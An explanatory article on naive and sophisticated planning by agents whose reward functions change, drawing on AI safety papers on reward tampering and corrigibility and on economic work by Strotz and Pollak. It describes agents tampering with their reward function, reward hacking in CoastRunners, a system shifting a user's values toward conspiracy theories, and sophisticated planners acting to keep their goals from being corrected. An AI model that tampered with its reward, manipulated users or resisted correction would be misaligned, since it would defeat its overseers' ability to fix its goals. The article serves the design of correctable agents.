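# Naive and sophisticated planning in agents whose reward function changes over time

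## What does it mean for an agent's reward function to change?

Naive and sophisticated planning are two ways for an agent to choose actions when its goals may change while it is still acting. Both kinds of planner judge the future by their current goals, but a naive planner assumes that it will keep pursuing those goals, while a sophisticated planner predicts that it will pursue whatever goals it has at the time. The economists Robert Strotz and Robert Pollak worked out the distinction in the 1950s and 1960s for people whose tastes change over time. Since the 2010s, artificial intelligence researchers have drawn a parallel distinction for reinforcement learning agents, whose reward functions can change. How such an agent plans affects whether it will resist its designers' corrections and whether it will try to protect its goals from damage.

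### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, usually a computer program, with rewards. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. The world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may face, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode of $m$ steps. In chess, the states are board positions and the actions are moves. The reward is 0 until the game ends, then 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss.

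In the textbook version of this set-up, the reward function never changes. But a real robot's reward function is a program running on a computer in the robot's surroundings, and programs can change. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) write the reward at time $t$ as $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where the reward parameter $\Theta_t$ specifies which reward function applies to the state $S_t$. They treat $\Theta_t$ as part of the world, so the agent's actions can alter it. For simplicity, they also assume that $\Theta_t$ has no direct effect on the rest of the world, so editing the reward program does not by itself move any objects. This assumption fails if, for example, other parties can read an agent's code and will only make a deal with an agent that has the right goals.

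Some changes to $\Theta_t$ are deliberate updates by the user. For example, a manufacturer may send out a new version of the reward program. In online reward modelling, a technique for tasks whose reward function is hard to write down, the user keeps giving feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a program recomputes $\Theta_t$ from all the feedback so far. The reward function may therefore change slightly at every step.

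Accidents, hackers and the agent itself can also change the reward function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess program that submits its moves through a buggy text interface. By sending a certain command instead of a move, the program can replace its goal with a function that returns 1, the highest possible value, whatever happens on the board. When an agent inappropriately influences which reward function is in force, this is called reward function tampering.

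Several related problems involve no change to the reward function. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) mentions an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that went round in a small circle, collecting points from the same targets and crashing into other boats. Its reward function was poor but stayed the same throughout. An agent that glues a picture in front of its camera changes the input to its reward function but not the function itself.

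When an agent learns about an initially unknown reward function from experience, its estimate of the function changes but the function itself does not. A good plan made before this learning already covers how to act on what the agent might find out, so learning does not bring the agent into conflict with its earlier plans. In online reward modelling, each round of feedback changes the agent's reward function if the agent adopts the latest estimate as its goal. If the agent instead treats the feedback as evidence about one fixed function that the user has in mind, only its knowledge changes.

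### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and Hutter illustrate their analysis with a gridworld, a small board of squares on which the agent moves about and shifts objects, much as in the puzzle game Sokoban. The 2019 layout has three rocks, one diamond and a goal area. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

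Each of the two parameters is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, so the intended setting is +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the intended setting gives a reward of 1 − 1 = 0 per step, while a setting of +1 for both gives 2. The reward function counts the objects in the goal area again at every step, so a rock keeps adding to the total reward, or subtracting from it, for as long as it stays there.

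Each parameter has its own tile on the board and flips when the agent stands on it. In the 2019 version, the game begins with the intended setting. The 2021 revision, which adds Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors, begins with a mistake in the implemented reward function, the one that computes the agent's reward. This function gives positive reward for rocks. The revision also adds a user tile that sets both parameters to their intended values, so the user can correct the mistake. The agent might cross the parameter tiles on purpose or because they lie on the shortest path to somewhere else.

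*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter for a wider audience, uses a variant with different rules from those above. Words on a board spell out the reward rule, and the agent can push the words around.

### Two objectives

If an agent's reward function can change, the instruction to maximize expected total reward is ambiguous. A predicted future includes a sequence of reward functions as well as a sequence of states, and the instruction does not specify which function should score each state.

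Suppose the agent is at time $k$. A standard RL agent chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)\right].$$

Here each future state gets its score from whatever reward function is in force when that state arrives. The sum is simply the reward that the agent expects to observe. Under current-reward-function optimization, the agent instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)\right].$$

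This objective differs from the standard one only in the subscript on $\Theta$. The current reward function scores every predicted state, however distant. Its parameters $\Theta_k$ are already settled when the agent chooses its action $A_k$, so no action can raise this total by changing the function that scores the states. In the standard objective, the parameters $\Theta_{k+1}, \Theta_{k+2}, \dots$ all enter the sum, and the agent may be able to influence every one of them.

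*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system can change its user's reward function. The system can show the user, Bob, conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially values being shown one at −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at +100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories three times, scoring each step by Bob's reward function at that moment gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while scoring all three steps by his initial reward function gives −300.

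A standard RL agent can wait for rewards to arrive and learn from them, but current-reward-function optimization requires an agent to score imagined futures with its present reward function. The agent must therefore be able to compute the score of a state it has never visited, which Everitt and Hutter call query access. They think this is feasible in many applications, since the reward function is usually a computer program that the agent can call. In the gridworld, it would be enough to give the agent the reward formula and tell it which tiles hold the parameters.

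Everitt and Hutter credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who they think may have been the first to encounter the problem of agents altering their own reward functions. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which reached print in 2007, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It can even replace its utility function, the formula for what it is trying to achieve, but only if the new version is "provably better according to the *old*" one. The typical utility function in the paper adds up reward inputs, which is closer to the standard objective. So Everitt and Hutter seem to have taken from him mainly the principle that an agent judges any proposed replacement by its current utility function. Schmidhuber did not name the idea. Everitt and Hutter called it "simulation optimization" in 2018 and renamed it "current-RF optimization"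 (RF for reward function) a year later.

### Time inconsistency

Under current-reward-function optimization, the agent chooses again at every step, scoring future states with the reward function it has at that step. At time $k$ it scores all later states with $\Theta_k$, and at a later time $j$ it scores the remaining states with $\Theta_j$. The agent therefore scores the states after time $j$ twice, and different states may be best under $\Theta_k$ and $\Theta_j$.

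Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent whose reward function at first rewards both rocks and diamonds and, after a certain step, rewards only diamonds. The agent may spend the early part of the episode carrying rocks to the goal area and the later part removing them to make room for diamonds. Suppose, for illustration, that two rocks lie in the goal area with ten steps left when the rock parameter flips from +1 to −1. The flip changes the value of leaving the rocks there for those ten steps from +20 to −20. The agent makes no calculation error at either time, but it spends much of its effort on work that it later undoes.

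This is time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best by today's valuation is not best by a later one, even without new information. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) gives nearly the same definition for plans in economics. For RL agents, *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) defines a time-consistent policy as one that agrees with previous plans, drawing on work by Marcus Hutter and Tor Lattimore.

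The condition about new information excludes ordinary changes of mind. A walker who turns back at a collapsed bridge has learned something, and a complete plan would have included turning back in that case. In the rocks example, the agent could know from the start at which step the parameter will flip, and its valuations before and after the flip would still conflict.

A changing reward function is one source of time inconsistency. Another is discounting, which means giving less weight to later rewards. If each extra step of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion (geometric discounting), plans stay consistent. If the weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, as in hyperbolic discounting, the agent's ranking of two future rewards can reverse as they come closer, even though its reward function stays the same. Much of the economic literature starts from this case.

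A standard RL agent stays consistent when its reward function changes. The quantity $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ has the same value whether the agent evaluates it at step 3 or step 30, so its later choices maximize what is left of the sum it was maximizing before. An agent that scored the whole episode by its first reward function would also be consistent, but it would need to remember that function. Everitt and Hutter observe that such an agent in practice optimizes its current memory of the initial function, so the analysis is much the same. Keeping the first function is also harmful if that function was wrong. In the 2021 gridworld, such an agent would keep valuing rocks after the user had corrected the mistake.

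### The two planners and their names

Since each action may serve a different reward function, Everitt and Hutter suggest treating the agent as several agents, one for each time step. Each of these agents, called a temporal self, makes its own decisions and has the reward function of its time step. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026), a paper on control theory, traces this approach to Strotz and describes the successive selves as players in a game.

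Current-reward-function optimization specifies how today's self values the future, but not what it should expect its later selves to do. An agent needs such an expectation to compare plans, which raises the question of whether today's self should take into account that its later selves may have different aims.

A naive planner chooses its action as if its later selves will use today's reward function. A sophisticated planner predicts its later selves' choices from their own reward functions, then chooses the action that is best by today's reward function given those choices. In the rocks example, before the flip, both planners would value rocks in the goal area but disagree about whether the rocks will stay there.

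The terms "naive" and "sophisticated" are the economists'. The AI papers have used several other pairs for what is essentially the same distinction, with TI standing for time inconsistency:

| Year | Source | Sophisticated planner | Naive planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Everitt and colleagues | realistic | ignorant |
| 2018 | Everitt and Hutter | self-corruption aware | self-corruption unaware |
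| 2019 | Everitt and Hutter | TI-aware | TI-unaware |
| 2021 | Everitt and Hutter, revised version | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |

The 2016 paper describes a third type, the "hedonistic" agent, which corresponds to the standard RL agent. The paper's model is narrower than the later ones because it covers only changes the agent makes to itself, not changes made by a user.

The names "ignorant" and "unaware" are a little misleading because they suggest an agent that does not know its reward function can change. An agent built on the assumption that nothing can alter its reward function would plan naively, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose model of the world includes such changes could also choose its actions by the "ignorant" rule. "TI-ignoring" describes that agent better, since it could predict the change correctly but would not use the prediction when planning.

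## How does each planner choose its next action?

Both planners evaluate the future with their current reward function and differ only in how they predict their own later actions. Everitt and colleagues treat evaluation and prediction as separate settings in their 2016 model.

The same separation appears in research on present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016), naive and sophisticated agents weigh present and future costs by the same formula, but only the sophisticated agent is realistic about how its present behaviour affects later costs.

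### The naive planner

Everitt and Hutter give pseudo-code for both planners. Small letters stand for actual values, so $s_t$ is the state the agent is in and $\theta_t$ is the reward parameter now in force. The naive planner, their Algorithm 3, goes through these steps at time $t$:

1. For each possible policy $\pi$, predict the states up to the end of the episode and add up their rewards under the current function:

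$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(S_{t+1}; \theta_t) + R(S_{t+2}; \theta_t) + \dots + R(S_m; \theta_t) \,\middle|\, s_t, \pi\right]$$

2. Find the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest $V^\pi$.
3. Take the action that $\pi^*$ gives for the current state.
4. At time $t+1$, start again with the new state and whatever reward parameter is then in force.

$V^\pi$ is the total reward the agent would collect, by its current reward function, if it kept control of all its later actions. The agent carries out only the first action of the plan before planning again. If its reward function has not changed, the rest of the old plan is still the best one available and the agent can continue with it. Otherwise, the agent may drop the plan.

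The formula above comes from the 2021 revision, which averages over all possible futures. The 2019 version scores each policy on a single simulated run. Its sum also includes the reward for the current state, but this doesn't affect the choice because every policy starts from that state.

Testing every policy separately would take far too long in practice. Ten states and three actions already allow $3^{10}$, or 59,049, ways of assigning an action to each state. But since one function scores the whole future, the agent can use the Bellman equation, a standard shortcut in RL. It computes the value of each state from the end of the episode backwards:

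$$V_k(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[R(S_{k+1}; \theta_t) + V_{k+1}(S_{k+1}) \,\middle|\, s, a\right]$$

The parameter is $\theta_t$ at every step $k$, however far ahead. This is what makes the calculation naive.

### The sophisticated planner

A sophisticated planner cannot simply pick the best policy for the rest of the episode, because today's self controls only today's action. It uses backward induction, which means solving the last choice first and then each earlier choice in the light of the later ones. In Algorithm 2, the planner does the following:

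1. Start with the last decision. For every pair of a state and a reward parameter, find the action that a self in that state with that parameter would take.
2. Move one step earlier, to time $k$. For every pair $(s_k, \theta_k)$ and every action $a_k$, compute

$$Q^*(s_k, \theta_k, a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(S_{k+1}; \theta_k) + \dots + R(S_m; \theta_k) \,\middle|\, s_k, \theta_k, a_k, \pi^*_{k+1:m}\right]$$

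where $\pi^*_{k+1:m}$ stands for the choices that the planner has already worked out for its later selves.

3. Record the action with the highest $Q^*$ as $\pi^*_k(s_k, \theta_k)$, the choice of the self at time $k$.
4. Repeat until reaching the present, then take the action $\pi^*_t(s_t, \theta_t)$.

The planner goes through all the pairs, including some that will never occur, because it does not know in advance which reward parameters its actions or its user will produce. If there are finitely many states, actions and steps, the procedure always ends with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no self gains by changing only its own action. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) shows this in a related setting.

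The two planners make the same choice at the last decision if they have the same reward function, because there is no later self to predict. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) works through this for an agent that must decide when to stop a process. The planners face different problems at the second-to-last decision, where the sophisticated planner has to take its next self's choice as given.

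The usual Bellman equation does not work for the sophisticated planner. In the rocks example, a later self that clears the two rocks avoids a loss of 20 by its own reward function but loses 20 by the earlier one. The earlier self can therefore use the later self's choice in its calculation, but not the score the later self gives that choice.

One remedy is to store a separate score for each point of view. Let $W_k(s, \theta', \theta)$ be the total future reward, as function $\theta$ counts it, when the agent is in state $s$ at time $k$ with function $\theta'$ in force. Then

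$$W_k(s, \theta', \theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(S_{k+1}; \theta) + W_{k+1}(S_{k+1}, \Theta_{k+1}, \theta) \,\middle|\, s, \theta', \pi^*_k(s, \theta')\right]$$

Here $\theta'$ determines the agent's actions, and $\theta$ determines how much those actions are worth. *Equilibrium control theory for Kihlstrom-Mirman preferences in continuous time* (2024) similarly pairs the value function with an auxiliary function and calls their two recursions the extended Bellman system. *Here, there and everywhere* also determines the equilibrium actions first and then derives the value function from them.

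### A worked example

The following example is an illustration made for this text. An agent acts twice. At step 2 it does either task A or task B. Its original reward function, Θ, gives 10 for A and 0 for B, while another function, Θ′, gives 0 for A and 10 for B. At step 1 the agent has three options:

- It can take a short path, which costs nothing but switches its reward function from Θ to Θ′.
- It can take a detour, which costs 1 and keeps Θ.
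- It can pay 2 to install a new function that gives 20 for either task.

Costs count the same under every function, so the new function does not cancel the price of installing it.

The sophisticated planner begins with step 2 and works out what each possible later self would do:

| Function in force at step 2 | Reward for A | Reward for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Θ | 10 | 0 | A |
| Θ′ | 0 | 10 | B |
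| Installed function | 20 | 20 | A or B |

The sophisticated planner then returns to step 1 and scores these choices by Θ. The next table compares its values with those of the naive planner and the standard RL agent.

| Option at step 1 | Standard RL agent | Naive planner | Sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Detour | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
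| Install new function | 20 − 2 = 18 | 10 − 2 = 8 | at most 10 − 2 = 8 |
| **Choice** | **Install** | **Short path** | **Detour** |

The standard RL agent evaluates step 2 with whichever reward function will be in force at that step. If it takes the short path, it will then do B and receive 10 from Θ′, which it values as much as receiving 10 from Θ for doing A. The installed function gives a reward of 20, so the agent gains more by installing it than it loses.

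The naive planner evaluates every outcome using Θ and assumes that it will do A at step 2 whichever option it takes. The options then differ only in their penalties, so it takes the short path. At step 2 it plans again using Θ′ and does B. It expected a reward of 10 but gets 0, as measured by Θ.

The sophisticated planner also scores everything by Θ, but it predicts that the short path leads to B. The detour subtracts 1 but secures a task worth 10, for a total of 9.

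Its value for installing the new function is at most 8 because a self that gets 20 either way has no reason to prefer A to B. The total by Θ is 10 − 2 = 8 if that self does A, 0 − 2 = −2 if it does B, and 3 on average if it tosses a coin. Everitt and colleagues let such ties break arbitrarily. The tie does not affect the decision here, since even 8 is less than 9.

With a penalty of 3, the detour would be worth 7, and the sophisticated planner would install the new function if it were sure that its later self would do A. The naive planner rejects the detour at any penalty above zero because it sees no benefit in keeping Θ.

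*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a test that separates the two planners. It calls a goal corrigible, or open to correction, if guaranteeing that the goal will survive updates sent through designated channels never changes which actions are best. Suppose the switch on the short path is such a channel, and the agent is guaranteed to keep Θ even if it goes that way. The naive planner's values stay at 10, 9 and 8, so it still takes the short path and passes the test in this example. For the sophisticated planner, the value of the short path rises from 0 to 10, so it abandons the detour and fails the test.

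### What each planner must compute and know

The naive planner needs a model that predicts future states from the current state and a policy. The model can leave out future reward functions because, in Everitt and Hutter's set-up, they don't directly affect the rest of the world, and the naive planner ignores their effect on its own later actions.

The sophisticated planner must also predict how its reward function will change. In the gridworld, it needs to know which tiles flip the parameters and what happens when it visits the user. It must also compute rewards under functions it does not yet have. If a manufacturer might send an update next week, the planner needs at least a set of probabilities over what the update might reward. Algorithm 2 assumes that all later selves are sophisticated planners with the same model of the world. This assumption does not affect the two-step example, where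 the only later self makes the last decision, but it matters in longer episodes.

The sophisticated planner also has to compute more. The gridworld has two reward parameters with two settings each, so there are four possible reward functions. At each time step, the naive planner needs one best action and one value per state. The sophisticated planner needs up to four actions per state, one for each reward function the agent might have at that step. If it uses the $W$ table above, it also needs up to 16 values per state, because it may have to evaluate the behaviour of a self with any of the four functions under each of the four. In online reward modelling, where each round of feedback can produce a slightly different function, a complete table could become unmanageably large.

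The sophisticated planner's table contains the right action for every state and reward function, so the planner can use it for the rest of the episode, provided that its model of the world does not change. The naive planner has to plan again whenever its reward function changes. Even so, Everitt and Hutter consider naive planners potentially simpler, because they need not anticipate how a changing reward function will affect later policies.

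### Mistaken beliefs and hypothetical objectives

In the worked example, the naive planner gave the short path a value of 10, although the path led to a result worth 0. This looks like a false belief about what it would do at step 2, and some naive planners do have such beliefs. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who discount later rewards hyperbolically. Leaving aside uncertainty about the world, their agents value an action $a$ in state $s$, at a delay of $d$ steps from the present, as

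$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\right]$$

where $U$ is the undiscounted reward, $k$ sets the strength of the discounting, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The two types of agent use the same formula but simulate $a'$ differently. The naive agent assumes that its later self will discount from today's standpoint, with delay $d+1$. The sophisticated agent sets the delay to 0 when it simulates the later choice, because the later self will regard that moment as the present. It still uses $d+1$ to score the result.

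Suppose that $k = 1$ and a hungry walker is three steps from a doughnut worth 10 and five steps from a café meal worth 16, with the doughnut shop on the way. At the start, the walker values the doughnut at 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal at 16/6, or about 2.7. At the door of the doughnut shop, it values the doughnut at 10 and the meal at 16/3, or about 5.3. A naive walker sets out for the café, wrongly expecting to walk past the shop, but goes in when it gets there. A sophisticated walker predicts from the start that it would go in.

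A naive planner need not have false beliefs, however. A designer can build an agent that models the world accurately but chooses the action that would be best if it controlled all its future actions. The value of 10 for the short path is then correct as the amount the present self could get, measured by Θ, if it also chose the task at step 2. Everitt and Hutter moved toward this view. Their 2019 version describes the naive planner's assumption as a belief and takes the sophisticated planner as the default because its beliefs match reality. Their 2021 revision describes the naive planner as optimizing "a hypothetical objective".

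*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) turns this idea into a general design method. The agent learns about the real world but plans in a "planning world", a model that its designers have deliberately made inaccurate. It finds the best action in that model and then performs it in the real world. In one design, people can send the agent new reward functions through an input terminal. This agent is in effect a naive planner, because in its planning world the current reward function scores all later steps and later signals from the terminal do not affect what the agent does.

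Holtman gives this agent a choice between making 10 paperclips and using the step to enter a new reward function into the terminal, one that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ per step. An agent with an accurate planning world, scored at each step by the function then in the terminal, enters the new function. In the deliberately inaccurate planning world, the new function is never used to score any step, so the agent makes the paperclips.

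A possible objection is that a clever enough agent would notice the inaccuracy in its planning world and correct for it. Holtman answers a similar objection about a stop button that has no effect on the agent in the planning world. The objection confuses the agent in the planning world with the real agent. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function as its goal, and pressing the button there does not interfere with that goal. Holtman accepts that the real agent might still damage the button for other reasons, such as errors in what it has learned.

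The designer can also leave the world model accurate and adjust the rewards. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, compare two gamblers. One is certain that a coin will land tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds. The other isn't certain, but it will receive the same fixed reward if the coin lands heads, whatever bets it has made. It will also bet on tails at any odds, because its bets only matter if the coin lands tails. They prove that the two kinds of agent behave alike in general, as long as the agent cannot influence the probability of the event (here, the coin landing heads).

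That condition fails in the worked example, where the agent's choice of path decides whether its reward function changes. For changes of reward function, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a one-off corrective reward, which the agent receives just after the change:

$$C = V^*(R, h) - V(R', \pi_A, h)$$

Here $R$ is the old reward function, $R'$ the new one, $h$ the history so far and $\pi_A$ the agent's actual policy. The correction adds the reward the agent could have expected under $R$ and subtracts the reward it now expects under $R'$. With this correction, the agent provably acts optimally for $R$ before the change and for $R'$ afterwards.

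The proof covers a switch between two given functions at a fixed time, but the same arithmetic works in the example. After the short path, the agent expects 10 from Θ′ and the correction is 10 − 10 = 0, for a total of 10. If it installs the new function, it expects 20, the correction is 10 − 20 = −10, and subtracting the penalty of 2 leaves 8. The detour totals 9. These totals match the naive planner's, but this agent correctly predicts that it will do B after taking the short path.

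Experience can turn a naive planner into a sophisticated one if its naivety comes from a false belief. An agent that wrongly believes its reward function will stay the same may see it change a few times and learn to expect further changes. More knowledge does not have this effect on an agent whose naivety comes from a hypothetical objective. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect the indifference that their methods produce to persist even in an agent much more capable than its controllers.

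A designer can also make an agent naive about some changes and sophisticated about others. Everitt and Hutter's 2019 version describes an agent whose future reward depends on two changeable components, but which anticipates changes to only one of them. Designers may also build a naive planner by accident. Suppose they want an agent to learn a fixed but unknown reward function from user data, and they program it to score all its simulated futures with its best guess from the data so far. Everitt and Hutter warn that this produces a naive planner, because the agent plans without accounting for what it will learn later.

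## Where does the distinction come from in economics?

The two planners first appeared in a problem about saving. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who has a fixed stock of some good and must decide how fast to use it up between time 0 and time $T$. The person earns no interest and faces no uncertainty. At time $\tau$, the person ranks consumption plans by

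$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

where $C(t)$ is consumption at time $t$, $u$ is the utility it brings at that moment, and $\lambda$ is a discount weight, which equals 1 for the present.

The weight $\lambda$ depends on the distance $t-\tau$ between a date and the present, which Strotz distinguished from the date itself. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday. That preference is part of $u$ and stays the same all year. If they also value the champagne more because the day is close, that effect comes from $\lambda$, which changes as the day approaches.

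The best plan at time 0 makes $\lambda(t)\,u_C(t)$ equal at every date, where $u_C$ is the extra utility from a little more consumption. If the product were higher at one date than at another, the person could gain by moving some consumption there. At a later time $\tau$, the person faces the same problem again with the remaining stock. The utility function is the same and the stock is what the plan predicted, but each future date is now closer, so its weight has changed.

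Suppose the person discounts hyperbolically, with a weight of $1/(1+t)$ for $t$ in years. In 1956, the person gives 1957 a weight of 1/2 and 1958 a weight of 1/3, a ratio of 3 to 2. Once 1957 arrives, the weights are 1 and 1/2, a ratio of 2 to 1. The person now wants to consume more in 1957, and leave less for 1958, than they planned in 1956.

The two plans agree only if the ratio between the weights on any two dates stays the same as both dates come closer. The weight must therefore fall by the same proportion with each year of distance, so that $\lambda(t) = k^t$ for some constant $k$. This is the geometric, or exponential, discounting described earlier, which Strotz called "the harmony case".

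The result depends on weights that reflect only how far away a date is. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives the more general condition that plans stay consistent whenever the weight given at date $t$ to a later date $s$ has the form $\sigma(s)/\sigma(t)$. For example, a person could give 1960 double weight in every plan made before then and never revise a plan because of it.

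Outside these cases, a person who keeps replanning follows only the beginning of each plan before switching to another. If the replanning is continuous, each plan lasts only an instant. Strotz called people who never notice this "spendthrifts". He thought most people start out with weights that fall steeply at first and then level off, which would explain why they resolve to begin saving next month. It would also explain why the US Army gave volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, which appealed to people who wanted the security of army life but preferred to delay the life itself.

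### Precommitment and consistent planning

Strotz described two strategies for a person who does notice. One is precommitment, removing or penalizing future options now so that a later self acts as today's self wishes. His paper opens with lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks to be tied up, and to have the ropes tightened if he begs for release. Strotz's everyday examples include savings clubs that paid poor interest and his own decision to take his salary in twelve monthly payments when he could have taken it in nine and earned interest.

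A free and reliable precommitment can only help a person, judged by their current preferences. Strotz therefore asked why people do not precommit more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which also makes them willing to pay to keep their options open.

The other strategy is consistent planning. The sophisticated planner uses this strategy, rejecting every plan that a later self would abandon and looking for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

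Strotz wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and he compared these selves to brothers. The oldest brother decides how to divide the yearly income from an estate, and each year the oldest dies and the next takes over. The current head of the family can set up a trust that his successors cannot undo, or give extra to his favourites now, knowing they will be out of favour later. In *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*, Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner trace the treatment of this idea as an explicit game to a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, in which the players are successive generations and the sophisticated path is an equilibrium.

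### Three planners at the gym

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a small example in which the strategies lead to different actions. An agent can buy a gym membership, with a reward of −1, or go home, with a reward of 0. If it buys the membership, it can then exercise, with a reward of −16, or go home. If it exercises, it receives a reward of 30 one step later for the benefits. A reward $t$ steps away is weighted by $1/(1+t)$.

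| Course of action | Value before buying | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | not available |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

Before buying, the agent likes the full course of exercise best. After buying, the exercise is immediate and counts in full, so the agent would rather go home.

The naive planner buys the membership because it expects to exercise, but then goes home. The sophisticated planner predicts that it would go home, so it compares the −1 from buying with the 0 from not buying and doesn't buy. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute planner, which carries out its original plan even after its preferences change. It buys the membership and exercises.

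All three planners act the same way under exponential discounting. If each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9, the full course is worth 8.9 at the start and 11 after buying, so all three exercise. If each step halves the weight, the course is worth −1.5 at the start, and none of them buys.

The resolute planner needs some record of the past. Skalse and Abate show that its best action in a given state can depend on when it reaches that state, because it still discounts from the start of the episode. The naive and sophisticated planners in their model can choose based on the current state alone.

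The example also shows the value of precommitment. Suppose the gym offers a contract with a penalty of 2 for members who skip the exercise. After buying, the agent would value going home at −2 and exercising at −1, so it would exercise. The sophisticated planner would therefore accept the contract and pay any fee below 1 for the penalty clause. The naive planner would pay nothing for the clause because it expects to exercise anyway.

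### What Pollak corrected

Robert Pollak returned to Strotz's problem in *Consistent Planning* (1968). Tyson credits him with the terms "naive" and "sophisticated", although Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, attributes "sophisticated" to a 1976 paper by Peter Hammond. Pollak also found a mistake in Strotz's formula for the consistent plan, but it did not affect Strotz's results about when plans conflict.

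Strotz concluded that a sophisticated person should replace their true discount function with an exponential one whose discount rate equals the true function's rate at zero delay. In his derivation, the self at time $\tau$ chooses how to spread a predetermined amount of consumption over a very short interval, so only its discounting over the next instant matters. It never decides how much of the stock to leave for later selves, which is the main decision in a saving problem.

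In *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, Encarnacion describes Pollak's alternative, in which the person replans at a fixed number of dates. Pollak applies backward induction to these dates, with the remaining stock as the state, so that each self considers only plans that its successors would carry out. He then lets the number of dates grow without limit.

Pollak showed that when utility is the logarithm of consumption, the sophisticated path found in this way is the same as the naive path. Strotz's formula gives a different path, so it cannot be the general solution. According to Encarnacion, Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

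The error can be large. Consider a person with logarithmic utility, a stock that must last ten years and the discount weight $1/(1+t)$, which falls at a rate of 100% a year at $t=0$. Strotz's formula applies that rate to the whole future, so only about 37% of the stock is left after one year, compared with about 65% on Pollak's path. A self that could choose how much to pass on would consume more slowly than the formula requires.

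Encarnacion also objected to Pollak's method, because it restricts each self to certain continuations of its plan. He took this to mean that the person can precommit after all, in which case nobody needs a consistent plan. But the restrictions in backward induction are predictions of what later selves will freely choose. His own proposal keeps Strotz's exponential function and picks a rate that gives the present the same weight relative to the whole future as it has under the original discount function. This avoids the excessive haste that Strotz's formula produces, but it gives the person a new objective, and a later self that still has the original discount function may not follow the resulting plan.

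Strotz did not formally define equilibrium among the selves, as *Who Are I* (2021) notes. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) models the game directly in continuous time and characterizes its equilibria in a way that answers Pollak's criticism.

### When the planners agree

The naive and sophisticated paths can coincide, as a three-period example shows. A consumer with logarithmic utility has a stock of 1 and gives the current period a weight of 1 and each later period a weight of 1/2. Under logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights, so the consumer first plans to consume 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

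The naive consumer eats 1/2 in the first period. In the second period the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the consumer divides the remaining half in the ratio 2 to 1. Actual consumption is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

The sophisticated consumer knows from the start that the second self will consume two thirds of whatever it receives. If the first self consumes $c$ and leaves $x = 1 - c$, it values the result at

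$$\ln c + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(\tfrac{2}{3}x\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{3}x\right) = \ln c + \ln x + \text{constant}$$

This is highest when $c = 1/2$, so the sophisticated consumer also ends up with 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The first self dislikes how its successor will divide the remainder, but with logarithmic utility that division only adds a constant to the first self's utility, so it does not affect how much to save.

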